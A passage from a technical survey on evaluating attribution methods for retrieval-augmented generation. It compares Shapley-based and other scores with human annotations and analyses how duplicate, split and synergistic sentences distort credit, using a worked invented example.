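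### Correct labels and correct scores can differ

In the Mira Dahl example, sentences A, B and C each state a fact in the argument for "the Lenna", so a reader asked which sentences support the answer would mark all three. Another reader might stop after finding enough evidence and mark only A and B. The table compares their labels with the correct scores from the earlier sections, and also includes the irrelevant sentence about the town hall.

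| | A | B | C | Town hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who marks all support | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reader who marks enough support | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley share, correctness | 67% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Shapley share, log-probability | 14% | 43% | 43% | 0% |
| Leave-one-out, correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of Shapley values have a perfect precision at 3 against the labels of the reader who marked all support, although A is the most important sentence in one set and the least important of the three in the other. The labels therefore can't show which division of credit is right. If the same reader rated A, B and C as equally important, the ratings would disagree with both sets of Shapley values without anyone having made a mistake, because the reader judges what each sentence says, while the Shapley value also takes into account that B and C can replace each other.

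The mismatch is more visible for the reader who stopped at A and B. B and C have the two highest Shapley values for the log-probability, so the Jaccard overlap at k = 2 is 1/3. Choosing two of the four sentences at random would give a slightly higher average overlap, 0.39. With correctness as v, A ranks first and B and C tie for second, so the overlap is 1 or 1/3 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

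People and methods can also disagree because there is more than one reasonable definition of an important input. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with an invented program that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the smallest set of words that preserves the rating of 0.9 is "very" and "good". But if the program returns 0 for any other text, the Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very" because it raises the rating whenever "very good" is incomplete, even though the program never reached the rule about "nice" when it rated this review. Both explanations follow from the program's rules, so a person who marks only "very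 good" has not shown that the Shapley values are wrong.

### Comparisons with labelled documents

For a given answer, a direct test would compare people's ratings of the retrieved sentences with the sentences' Shapley, LIME or *ContextCite* scores. There is very little evidence of this kind. The closest comparisons use whole documents as sources, or reuse sentence labels that annotators made for another purpose.

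Patel and colleagues took 100 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO, with six sources per question. They considered the datasets' own labels too noisy, so their two annotators relabelled every source as relevant or irrelevant. For each question, they compared the sources labelled relevant with the same number of top-scoring sources. This makes the task easier for every method than it would be in practice, where a user would not know in advance how many sources are relevant.

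On MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1 nano as the language model, MaxShapley had a Jaccard overlap of 0.88 with the labels. If every question had exactly two relevant sources, this score would mean that MaxShapley found both in 82 per cent of questions and one in the rest. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, MaxShapley matched the labels better than exact Shapley values. Patel and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent grading of the regenerated answers, which adds noise to the exact values.

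The choice of labels may explain the result equally well. The annotators read each source and judged its relevance. MaxShapley's judge model reads each source and rates how well it supports the answer's key points, which is nearly the same task. The exact values measure how the graded answer changes when sources are missing, so they can differ from the labels even without noise. Patel and colleagues call annotated relevance "a related but distinct concept" from Shapley attribution. The comparison is therefore good evidence that MaxShapley finds relevant documents, but little evidence of whether those documents influenced the model.

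In a side experiment on HotpotQA, they removed one sentence at a time, measured the change in the judge's grade, and averaged the changes over each document. The Jaccard overlap with the document labels was 0.26, compared with 0.52 when they removed whole documents. Random choice gives 0.24 if two of the six documents are relevant, and more if three are, so the sentence-level scores were about as good as chance. The averaging probably contributed, because one essential sentence among ten gives its document only a tenth of its own score. Grading noise also matters more when each deletion changes the answer only slightly.

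All the Shapley methods gave weaker results on MS MARCO. MaxShapley's rank correlation with exact Shapley values was moderate on that set but strong on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Patel and colleagues say that MS MARCO's sources can confuse even human readers, and that the language model had more trouble writing coherent and correct answers from them. If an answer is incoherent, the sources that shaped it may not be the ones a person finds relevant to the question. Disagreement between annotators is an unlikely cause, since they agreed as often on MS MARCO as on HotpotQA. The exact Shapley values may also have been less reliable on MS MARCO, because the judge had reference answers only for the other two sets.

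The choice of labels matters most on MS MARCO, where a method's result could change substantially depending on whose labels researchers use. The original annotators graded passages from 0 to 3, and Patel and colleagues counted 2 and 3 as relevant. Their new labels fully matched the original ones for only a quarter of the questions, compared with more than half for each of the other datasets.

MaxShapley's instructions also affect the result. On an earlier sample of 30 questions per dataset, leaving out a step that merges repetitive key points raised the overlap on MuSiQue from 0.76 to 0.89, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO. On all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set, the average overlap was above 0.70. The relabelled sample mostly contained questions that need two facts, and overlap was lower on questions that need three or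 more.

### Comparisons with labelled sentences

Li and colleagues note that the question-answering datasets now in use have correct labels only for sentences, not for phrases or words. Even a method that scores tokens has to add up its scores by sentence to use them. *TokenShapley* does this for 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, taking the five highest-scoring sentences for each:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
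|---|---|---|---|
| *TokenShapley* | 0.344 | 0.528 | 0.417 |
| *ContextCite*, 256 ablations | 0.339 | 0.523 | 0.412 |
| *ContextCite*, 64 ablations | 0.334 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| *ContextCite*, 8 ablations | 0.268 | 0.425 | 0.329 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.084 | 0.107 | 0.094 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The precision figures look low partly because there are fewer correct sentences than guesses. Precision and recall together imply roughly three correct sentences per question, so even a perfect method could not have reached a precision much above 0.65 with five guesses per question.

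*ContextCite*'s results improve by a quarter as the number of ablations rises from 8 to 256. The human labels stay the same, so with few ablations a good part of the mismatch between scores and labels came from sampling error in the scores. Most of the improvement came by 64 ablations, and more sampling would probably not remove the remaining mismatch.

*TokenShapley* leads *ContextCite* by 0.005, a negligible difference, whereas *ContextCite* always had the higher LDS in the removal tests by Trinh and colleagues. The settings differ, but the two methods can evidently be equally good at finding the labelled sentences and unequal at describing what the model does without them. *TokenShapley* looks for context tokens that match the answer, and sentences that contain the answer's words are likely to be labelled as correct whether or not the model relied on them.

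Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, used the supporting sentences that human annotators marked in HotpotQA. Their method scores groups of sentences that affect the answer jointly, so precision at k needs a small change. If R is the set of marked sentences and Sᵢ is the group with the i-th largest score, then

Recovery@r = (1/r) × Σ |R ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|, summed over i from 1 to r.

For each of the top r groups, the measure takes the share of sentences that the annotators marked, then averages these shares. Kang and colleagues set r to 10 and explained answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At every number of ablations, SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than two other methods that score groups of up to three. It also came close to its best result with far fewer ablations than they needed. In one context of 128 sentences, its highest-scoring group of three was exactly the three sentences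 the annotators had marked.

If annotators marked only two sentences, even an ideal list reaches a Recovery@10 of only 0.77. Just three groups consist entirely of marked sentences (each one alone and the pair), so the other seven must contain something else. The measure also doesn't reward a method for finding the complete set. A list that starts with each marked sentence separately gets as much credit for those entries as a list that starts with the group that produced the answer. For groups of one, Recovery@r is the same as precision at r, so Kang and colleagues could have included ordinary Shapley and Banzhaf values. They compared SPEX only with other group methods here, so this test doesn't show whether single-sentence Shapley values match the annotators better or worse than those methods do.

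Sanchez and Yu criticised this comparison in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026). Bin Yu co-wrote both papers. Sanchez and Yu propose a five-level scheme for grading explanation methods, and judge that SPEX only partly meets the level that requires a check against trusted experts. They object that the annotations are a flat set, while SPEX reports how inputs combine, and that no expert reviewed the output itself.

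They describe the annotations as words, but the objection also applies to the labelled sentences that Kang and colleagues used. For Mira Dahl, the flat set {A, B, C} doesn't show that A is necessary and that B and C are alternatives. A method whose scores implied that the model needed all three could match this set as well as one whose scores implied that any one was enough. HotpotQA also dates from 2018, years before the model that Kang and colleagues explained. Its annotators marked what a reader needs to reach the correct answer, and could not have marked what that model would use.

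### Evidence from other tasks

Studies outside RAG have compared Shapley values with human judgements more directly. Sun and colleagues explained two kinds of decision by BERT and BART, two language models much smaller than those in current RAG systems. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Human annotators had marked the important words in both datasets. Sun and colleagues measured agreement by average precision, which averages the precision at each point in the ranking where another marked token appears:

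| Model and task | Shapley values | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 75.5% | 77.6% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| BERT, FEVER | 58.1% | 56.9% | 61.1% | 63.1% |
| BART, SNLI | 65.7% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 73.3% |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Shapley values matched the annotators less well than random tokens did in all four cases. But in removal tests on the same models and tasks, Shapley values always beat random choice. For BART, they were the best of the three methods at finding tokens whose removal changed the decision. Sun and colleagues see a trade-off in which the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to people.

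The table gives only limited support for such a trade-off. Integrated gradients, which derive scores from the slope of the model's output, also did worse than random tokens in every row, so the problem isn't specific to Shapley values. Random tokens probably score so well because the annotators marked a large share of the words, which leaves little room for any method to do much better. Sun and colleagues also estimated the Shapley values with KernelSHAP. In Yang's experiments, described earlier, its token rankings could change greatly with the random seed, which would lower agreement with any fixed set of labels.

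Another finding is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, explanations made up of pairs of words or phrases agreed least with human-marked pairs when the scores came from Shapley values. The detailed results show this pattern in all four comparisons for BERT but in only one of four for BART.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Shapley values help people make decisions. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets about financial and other risks. The inputs were tables of facts about a person or payment, not text. Participants saw a model's risk score, with or without an explanation based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value, and did not know which version they saw. The versions differ in what replaces a missing fact, which is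 similar to choosing whether to delete a sentence or replace it with a placeholder.

The table shows four of the eight versions. In the deletion test, a lower number means removing the top-scoring facts made the model uncertain sooner. The other columns give odds ratios, so 1.5 means the odds of a better outcome were 50% higher. The ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to giving no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average over all explanations.

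| What replaces a missing fact | Deletion test | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Random values, each drawn separately | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the decision | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

The version that did best in the deletion test was the least clear to participants. None of the standard measures of explanation quality predicted higher clarity or confidence once the analysis controlled for case difficulty and participant experience. Participants were less confident when scores were concentrated on a few facts, although designers often assume such scores are easier to understand.

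None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but confidence was higher with every version than with no explanation, by amounts ranging from negligible to substantial. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations make people trust a model more without helping them notice its errors. The accuracy results are imprecise. The estimate of 1.04 has a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the study does not rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also caution that results may differ for language. A RAG user can read the highlighted sentence and check whether it supports the answer, which a fraud analyst could not do with a bar chart.

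### Finding the cause of a mismatch

Scores and labels can disagree for three main reasons. The score may be wrong because of sampling error or a distorted ablation. The score may be right, but the model may have used different evidence from a human reader. Or the score and the label may both be right, because the annotators judged something other than what the score measures. An overall precision or Jaccard figure combines all three kinds of disagreement.

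An experiment could separate them by applying the same credit rule to people and to the model. It would use invented facts, so that neither has prior knowledge, and no more than four or five sentences, so that exact values are affordable. For Mira Dahl, it could run as follows:

1. Readers mark the sentences that support "the Lenna", as in an ordinary annotation study.
2. Other readers each see a few subsets of the sentences and say whether those sentences alone establish the answer. The share who say yes is a human version of v(S).
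3. The software runs the model on every subset, with v equal to 1 if the model answers "the Lenna", and calculates exact Shapley values for both the model and the readers.
4. The software replaces "Orvik" in sentence A with "Velby", a town that the other sentences don't mention, and runs the model again.

The readers' judgements in the second step can be turned into Shapley values in the same way as the model's answers. Readers who judge the subsets correctly produce the familiar 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, even if the same people would mark all three sentences as equally supportive. The results would then point to different causes:

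| Cause of the mismatch | Original estimate (A, B, C) | Exact values for the model | Values from readers | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | No longer the Lenna |
| Model repeats the only river it finds | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Still the Lenna |
| Labels record support, not credit | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | No longer the Lenna |

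The edit in the fourth step also helps detect problems with deletion, because it changes a fact but leaves the prompt grammatical and the sentences in place. If deleting A changes the answer but editing Dahl's birthplace to Velby does not, the deletion probably had a side effect, and the exact Shapley values are as misleading as the estimate.

For longer answers, the measurement should focus on the disputed words. *Cited but Unused* tested how well different measures identify cited text that the model did not use. It reports AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the context reached 0.79 at the disputed token and 0.67 over the whole sentence. Scores for removing whole passages reached 0.59 to 0.67. In an answer such as "Her town lies on the Lenna", the probability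 of "Lenna" is therefore a better guide to what the model used than the probability of the whole sentence.

The readers should not know the scores, since people tend to find reasons for a highlight once they have seen it. Sanchez and Yu recommend blind reviews with negative controls. They cite a study of heart disease in which biologists judged a mix of high-ranked, middle-ranked and random gene pairs without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly. Random sentences could serve as controls here. They would also keep the labels from being almost all "yes", so that kappa could measure whether the readers agree beyond the obvious cases.

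## Sentences that repeat or depend on one another

A retrieved sentence may repeat another sentence, add to it, or be useless without it. Nematov and colleagues define these three relations for documents and illustrate them with invented facts:

- Redundancy: either document is enough. The question asks about the weather in Suvsambil, and two documents both report sunshine there.
- Complementarity: each document supplies a different part of the answer. The question asks for the professions of two people, and each document covers one of them.
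- Synergy: neither document is of any use without the other. The question asks about the weather in Suvsambil's capital. One document names the capital and the other gives the weather in that city.

The value function shows which relation holds. For two sources X and Y, the interaction is

v({X, Y}) − v({X}) − v({Y}) + v(no sources).

Redundant sources have a negative interaction and synergistic sources a positive one. The interaction is zero if the two contributions simply add up. The table gives a pure case of each relation, with v equal to 0 for the empty prompt:

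| Relation | v({X}) | v({Y}) | v({X, Y}) | Interaction | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Complementarity | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, and so are the Banzhaf values. A user who sees two scores of 1/2 can't tell whether deleting one source would leave the answer intact or destroy it. Nematov and colleagues say that the documents' utility values cannot separate complementary documents from duplicates. That is true of the Shapley values, because averaging removes the difference, but the subset values they are computed from do separate the two cases, since a duplicate adds nothing when the other copy is already present.

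### What a copy does to the scores

In the Mira Dahl example, sentence A gives her birthplace and is synergistic with each of the river sentences, B and C. B and C are redundant with each other. If v is correctness and the prompt contains only A and B, each scores 1/2. Adding C changes the scores to 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The total score for the river information falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the prompt now states the river twice.

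In general, suppose k sentences name the river. In a random order, A comes before all k of them with probability 1/(k + 1); otherwise, A completes the answer. A therefore scores k/(k + 1), and the river sentences share the remaining 1/(k + 1).

By contrast, copies of a fact that is sufficient by itself share a fixed total credit. If the question were "Which river runs through Orvik?", B alone would answer it. In any order, the first river sentence would receive all the credit, so k copies would share a total of 1.

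| Sentences naming the river | A | Each river sentence | River sentences together | Each, if the river alone is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/5 |

With five copies, each river sentence scores 0.03. The cut-off of 0.05 that Patel and colleagues use to suppress grading noise would set all five to zero, so the explanation would contain no sentence that names the river.

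The loss is smaller when v is the log-probability, because the river's name alone raises the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With only A and B in the prompt, B scores 5.99 out of a total of 6.68. With C added, B and C together score 5.76.

### What splitting does to the scores

Splitting a necessary sentence has the opposite effect. Suppose the prompt contains only A and B, and A is written as two sentences: "Mira Dahl was a painter. She was born in Orvik." The first sentence identifies "She", so the model needs both sentences as well as B. Each of the three scores 1/3, and the biography's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If C is in the prompt too, that share rises from 2/3 to 5/6. Joining the two sentences with a semicolon would reverse the change, so a Shapley score depends partly on how the software divides text into sentences.

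The same calculation appears in work on paying for data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study people who supply training data and can pose as several suppliers. If n suppliers are all necessary and one of them splits into k, that supplier's payment is multiplied by

nk / (n + k − 1).

For n = 2 and k = 2 this is 4/3, because the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For n = 1 it is always 1, so splitting gains nothing when there is no other sentence to take credit from.

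The example also proves that no payment rule can both pay every reported name its Shapley value and make splitting unprofitable, because paying Shapley values gives the supplier 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it. The gain shrinks with each added name, however. With two necessary suppliers, a second name adds 1/6 and a third adds 1/12, so a modest fee for each name would limit splitting.

The same incentive would arise if a search company paid publishers by Shapley value. The publisher of the biography could earn a third more by putting its two halves on separate sites. Copying would raise a publisher's payment less reliably than splitting. If the publisher of B posts a second copy while a rival publishes C, the two copies earn 1/12 each, so the publisher still receives 1/6 in total. The rival's payment falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and A's publisher gains the difference. If B or C could answer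 the question without A, the second copy would raise the share of B's publisher from 1/2 to 2/3.

Banzhaf values remove the incentive to split in the two-sentence case. If the biography is split in two, each half scores 1/4, so their total stays at 1/2. If it is split into three, the total falls to 3/8. But the scores no longer add up to a fixed total. If a payer rescales them so that they do, each of the three sentences after the two-way split receives 1/3, and the gain from splitting returns.

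Burnat and Davidson propose grouping data that appears to have a common origin, keeping a representative of each group, and computing scores between groups. They simulated eight suppliers of data for a classification task. Under ordinary Shapley payments, a supplier who duplicated data and spread it over several names multiplied its payment by 1.74. Grouping near-identical items lowered this multiplier to 0.96. When a supplier divided its data among three names without copying anything, grouping by similarity did not help. The multiplier was 1.60 without grouping and 1.61 with it. A looser similarity threshold raised it to 1.84 because the software then merged unrelated suppliers.

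These experiments value training data, not retrieved sentences, but the same difficulty arises with retrieved sentences. "Mira Dahl was a painter" and "She was born in Orvik" share little text, so only a record of who owns each site could link them. The right threshold also varied with the material. For news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 removed the gain from near-duplicates, but thresholds of 0.95 or more did not. For one set of images, any threshold of 0.90 or more worked.

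### Does the first of two duplicates deserve more credit?

In their third experiment, Nematov and colleagues tested how attribution methods treat related documents. They used chatbots to write 20 invented cases for each of the three relations and checked them by hand. Each question came with ten documents, two relevant ones followed by eight irrelevant ones. Mistral-7B answered every question twice, with the two relevant documents swapped the second time.

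The first of two near-duplicates consistently scored higher. In the elbow-greeting example described earlier, position and copied wording were both possible causes, and the Shapley formula helps to separate them. For any two sources X and Y, the difference between their scores is

φ_X − φ_Y = Σ w(T) × [v(T ∪ {X}) − v(T ∪ {Y})], summed over all sets T of the other sources.

The weights w(T) are positive and add up to 1. Every prompt in this formula contains exactly one of the two duplicates. Since the duplicates occupy the first two places in the full prompt, the remaining one always comes first, followed by the documents in T. Swapping X and Y in the full prompt therefore changes none of these shorter prompts. If the answer stayed the same, the gap between the two scores would also stay the same. The argument also holds for exact leave-one-out and Banzhaf scores, which change only the weights.

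The gap in scores reversed because the answer's wording changed, which must be the cause if the software deletes documents without leaving numbering or blank space behind. Position matters when the model writes the answer, because the model copies the document it reads first. The higher score then correctly indicates where the wording came from. It would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the other document could not have supplied the fact.

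One published result does not fit this account. Nematov and colleagues also see a position bias in a complementary case, where the question asks for the two functions of a magical loom. The printed answer is the same in both orders, so the gap between exact scores should not have changed. Their prompts may have kept some trace of the original order, or the printed answers may be incomplete. The example is weak evidence in any case, because a model could write the printed answer, that the loom "performs two functions", from the question alone, without naming either function.

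### Two-step questions

Nematov and colleagues expected a good method to give high scores to both documents in a synergistic pair. Instead, on average, every method gave a higher score to the document that contained the final answer, for all three models they tested. They conclude that the methods undervalue the document needed for the first step.

Under the formula for the gap, however, a consistent gap means that one document alone makes the answer more likely than the other does. If neither document were useful alone, v(T ∪ {X}) and v(T ∪ {Y}) would be equal for every T, and so would the exact Shapley values. The pairs are therefore not synergistic in the log-probability that the methods divide, even though the question logically requires both documents.

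In the published example, the question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. One document says that Lyra Vael is the most popular actor. The other says that Lyra Vael "commands a salary of approximately 50 million Credits per major project", and the answer repeats those words. The second document contains both the name and the salary, so a model given only this document can guess the whole answer. The first document only confirms that she is the right actor. A and B have the same relation under log-probability, where they score 0.69 and 5.99.

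Nematov and colleagues swapped the two documents to rule out an effect of position, and the gap remained. The swap adds no evidence, because the answer was identical in both orders and so the gap could not have changed.

Their complaint still matters to a reader who wants to check the reasoning, since the answer is wrong if Lyra Vael is not the most popular actor. Equal credit requires a different v, such as one that is 1 only when the documents establish the answer. Applying another credit rule to the same log-probabilities would not make the credit equal. With two relevant documents, X and Y, and eight that have no effect, the scores of X and Y differ by exactly v({X}) − v({Y}) under leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley.

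### Repeated facts in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often long documents repeat a fact. They used two existing sets of questions about illustrated documents such as financial reports and research papers. In the first set, 19.5 per cent of the test questions depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the location marked as correct. The second set supplies 15 retrieved passages and images per question, and for 52 per cent of questions, at least two of the 15 supported the same fact. Claude, an AI model, made the annotations, and two people checked 60 questions. The errors they found were mostly copies that Claude had missed, so the true figure for the first set may be closer to a third. Copies were most common in financial reports and often took a different form from the original, such as a sentence restating a value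 from a chart.

They then hid facts from four models. Each prompt contained six pages, at least one of which contained the fact. The table covers only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing was hidden.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked location hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
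| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76% | 20% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of these questions, hiding one location left the answer correct, but hiding all of them made it wrong. A leave-one-out test, which removes one location at a time, would therefore suggest that the answer did not depend on the fact. These results show the problem in real documents, although the samples are small and every prompt included a copy by design. Hiding text was also an imperfect test for InternVL3 and GPT-6.1. They still answered too many comparison questions without known copies correctly after the text was hidden, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the input.

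Yuan and colleagues also ran *ContextCite* with 128 ablations on the text-only model, using blocks of text as sources. When only one block stated the fact, that block had an average score of 32.8 and an average rank of 2.7. When there were copies, the marked block averaged only 10.1 and ranked thirteenth, but the blocks that stated the fact had a combined score of 30.6, close to the 32.8 for a single block. This resembles the case where one statement of the fact is sufficient and its copies share an unchanged total. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions and the scores are not adjusted for answer length. The rankings were also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.46 between those from 64 ablations and those from 128.

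Copies can also distort the benchmarks used to judge attribution methods. DocAttriBench identifies the correct locations by hiding parts of a page and measuring the effect on the answer. Of the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues had annotated, it includes 68 per cent of those without a copy and 37 per cent of those with one. A method can therefore score well on such a benchmark while rarely being tested on repeated facts.

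Their remedy is to find all the copies and hide them together. Their software extracts the fact from the marked location, searches for candidate passages, and has a model check whether each one states the same fact. In each of the three models they tested this way, hiding the passages it found had 78 per cent of the effect of hiding every annotated copy. But across whole documents, the software found only about half of the pages with copies. A simpler rule, hiding every block that contains the key number or phrase, removed the answer at least as well but covered three times as much of the page. If B and C both name the river, neither approach shows which one the model read, and removing B or C alone doesn't either.

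### The same scores can have different best orders

Sentence scores are often meant to rank the sentences, for instance to choose which ones to keep. A common test adds the sentences one at a time in ranked order and sums the values of v recorded after each addition, so a good ranking makes v rise early. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that Shapley values do not contain enough information to find the best order.

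Two value functions for Mira Dahl illustrate the problem. One is the log-probability, with Shapley values of 0.92 for A and 2.88 each for B and C. The other is an artificial function in which each sentence always adds exactly its own Shapley value. The Shapley values of the two functions are identical, but their best orders differ:

| Order of adding | Log-probability after each step | Sum | Independent sentences after each step | Sum |
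|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 5.30, 5.30, 6.68 | 17.28 | 2.88, 5.76, 6.68 | 15.33 |
| B, A, C | 5.30, 6.68, 6.68 | 18.67 | 2.88, 3.80, 6.68 | 13.37 |

The Shapley ranking puts B and C first. This would be the best order if the sentences acted independently, but it is not the best for the real log-probability, because C adds nothing once B is included.

For any set of three or more sources, the theorem divides all possible orders into at least two groups. For any value function and any of these groups, there is another value function with the same Shapley values whose best orders all lie in that group. A ranking computed only from the Shapley values therefore fails for some value functions. The theorem does not establish how often this happens with real prompts.

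Li and colleagues state the result for adding sources, but it also holds for removing them. Replacing v(S) with the loss from deleting S, v(all sources) − v(all sources without S), leaves every Shapley value unchanged, and the best order for adding sources under this new function is the best order for removing them under v. The best orders for adding and removing can differ under the same value function. For the log-probability, removing B, C and then A lowers v fastest, while adding B, A and then C raises it fastest, so no single ranking is best for both.

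### Interaction scores

Interaction scores keep some of the information that single scores lose. The interaction defined at the start can be averaged over all subsets of the other sentences, just as the Banzhaf value averages single contributions. In the Mira Dahl example, with correctness as v, the average interaction is +1/2 for A and B, +1/2 for A and C, and −1/2 for B and C. The signs show that A works together with each river sentence and that the river sentences can replace each other.

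Twenty sentences form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so calculating and explaining every group's effect can become unmanageable. SPEX, the method by Kang and colleagues whose groups partly matched human annotations, assumes that only a few groups matter, all of them small. It uses a form of Fourier transform to write v as a sum with one term for every possible group. It then chooses its ablations using a pattern from error-correcting codes, so it can find the few large terms without measuring all the others. If many groups have moderate effects, the assumption fails and SPEX can miss them.

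ProxySPEX, a later method from the same research group, uses about a tenth as many model runs. It fits a series of small decision trees to the ablations and identifies the important groups from the trees. It relies on the observation that when a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. Synergy among three sentences fits this pattern. If the answer needs B and both halves of the biography, each pair of these three sentences has an average interaction of +1/2.

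### The least core

The least core is another way to divide the total, based on the claims that groups of sources could make instead of an average over orders. It looks for scores xᵢ that add up to v(all sources) and satisfy

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) − ε, summed over the sources i in S, for every subset S,

with the smallest possible ε of zero or more. Each group should thus receive at least what it could achieve alone, or fall short by as little as possible.

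With correctness as v, the least core gives A a score of 1 and B and C scores of 0. The model can produce the answer from A and B without C, so the scores of A and B must add up to the full total, which leaves 0 for C. The same argument with A and C leaves 0 for B. These are the leave-one-out scores, so the least core does not solve the problem of copies in this example. It does not solve the problem of splitting either. When the two biography sentences and B are all necessary, any division of the total without negative scores meets the conditions. The usual tie-break chooses the most equal division, 1/3 each, which again gives the biography 2/3.

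Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, recommend the least core for a different problem, in which a feature helps when little else is visible but does harm when everything else is present. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to most of the rest of the image lowered the classifier's score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80. The Shapley value still gave the fire 3.60, because it helped in versions that showed less of the image, while the least core gave it 0.85. A retrieved sentence could behave the same way, for example if it helps when no other sentence names the right river but lowers the correct answer's score in a full prompt. Nagarajan and colleagues tested image classifiers, though, not text.

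Computing the least core requires solving a linear program with one constraint for every subset of sentences, which means more than a million constraints for 20 sentences. In practice the software samples the constraints, and Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 for images of 64 patches. The least core has a mixed record at ranking sources. Li and colleagues compared it with Shapley-type scores and several new rules on decision trees for 12 tabular datasets, and it ranked the features best on two.

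### Minimal subsets that reproduce the answer

A different approach returns sets of sentences instead of scores. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look for a subset from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. The subset is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. In the Mira Dahl example, with correctness as v, the minimal subsets are {A, B} and {A, C}. They show that the model needs A and either B or C, which is unclear from the scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

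Their system, BLIP, finds one such subset in two stages:

1. Divide the text into about 20 blocks and rank them by similarity to the question and answer. Find a set of top-ranked blocks that reproduces the answer, either by adding blocks one at a time or by repeatedly halving the range to search.
2. Delete sentences from these blocks, singly or in growing batches, as long as the answer stays equivalent. Repeat until no sentence can go.

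The first stage saves most of the work. Deleting one sentence at a time from complete documents of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. Lin and colleagues report that BLIP costs about as much as asking the original question. Asking a model which sentences it used is less reliable. The sentences three models listed reproduced the answer in only 53 to 74 per cent of cases.

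Removing one sentence at a time can miss smaller subsets that give the same answer, so a minimal subset may be larger than necessary. Suppose a model gives the answer from the first of four sentences alone, from the first three together and from all four, but from no other subset. BLIP returns the first three sentences, because deleting any one of them changes the answer, even though the first alone is enough. Such cases seem uncommon. In tests with three models, at least 96 per cent of cases on average had an unbroken chain of subsets that gave the answer, each one sentence smaller than the last, from the full text down to the minimal subset.

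A subset can also reproduce the answer for the wrong reason. If a model that sees only B answers "the Lenna" because no other river is named, {B} is a minimal subset, and the explanation omits Dahl's birthplace. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the question asks when a paper was published, and one subset contains the right year only because it cites a different paper from that year. When the answer is an average, a minimal subset can be meaningless. For example, the number 3 alone reproduces the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

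Returning several subsets helps a reader find the one that supports the answer, and BLIP can search for them by dividing the text into halves. But the printed algorithm looks for evidence in separate stretches of text. If A, B and C are consecutive blocks, it finds {A, B} and then examines C alone, so it never finds {A, C}. A complete list would also become too long to read. If an answer needs three facts and four different sentences in the prompt state each fact, there are 64 minimal subsets. Even the full list wouldn't show how much each sentence changed the answer's probability.

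## Answers the model already knew

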